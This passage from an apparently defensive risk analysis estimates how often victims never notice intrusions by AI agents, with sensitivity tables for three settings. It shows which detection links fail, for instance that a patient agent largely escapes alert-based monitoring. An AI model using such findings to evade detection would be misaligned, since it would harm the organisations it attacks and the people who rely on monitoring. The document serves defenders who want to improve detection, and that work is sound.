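The table shows how moving each input from its low value to its high value, while keeping the others at their middle values, changes the chance that the victim never notices.

| Input moved from low to high | Well-monitored company, noisy agent | Small firm, little monitoring | Patient agent, no EDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 36% → 32% | 88% → 84% | 83% → 76% |
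| Alert | 41% → 32% | 88% → 84% | 83% → 74% |
| Investigation | 51% → 25% | 89% → 82% | 82% → 78% |
| Recognition | 51% → 28% | 88% → 84% | 81% → 78% |
| Other discovery | 40% → 25% | 94% → 72% | 89% → 61% |

The well-monitored company would gain most by making sure that someone investigates the important alerts and can tell an attack from a malfunction. More logging would barely help, because a noisy agent already leaves plenty of records.

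Improving any one link makes little difference at the small firm, because the others remain weak. Even perfect alerts, for example, are of little use if nobody reads them. Paying an outside company to monitor the network could improve all four links together. If that raised them to the well-monitored company's middle values, the chance of never noticing would fall from 86% to 38%.

For the patient agent, discoveries made without an alert matter most, which supports Mandiant's advice to search stored records regularly. This result is less certain than the others because that input is not based on measurement and has a wide range. A narrower range would make these discoveries look less important.

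Whether the victim notices before the agent reaches its goal depends most on timing. For the well-monitored company, raising the timing input from low to high reduces the chance of failing to notice in time from 94% to 65%, while raising the investigation input reduces it only from 89% to 79%.

The average across all victims also depends on whom agents attack. Suppose 70% of agent intrusions hit small firms, 25% are noisy intrusions at well-monitored companies and 5% are patient ones on systems without EDR. With the middle-case estimate for each setting, victims would never notice about 73% of the intrusions. If the shares were 30%, 60% and 10%, the figure would be about 54%. There are no good data on the real shares, so the average is even less certain than the estimates for each setting.

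A single company doesn't have to guess the shares, and it can replace some of the other judgements with its own measurements. The freight company could run a harmless simulation of a complete intrusion and count the records and alerts, then run an unannounced red-team exercise to see whether anyone investigates and how long it takes. One exercise would not give a reliable percentage, but it could reveal a step in detection that fails.
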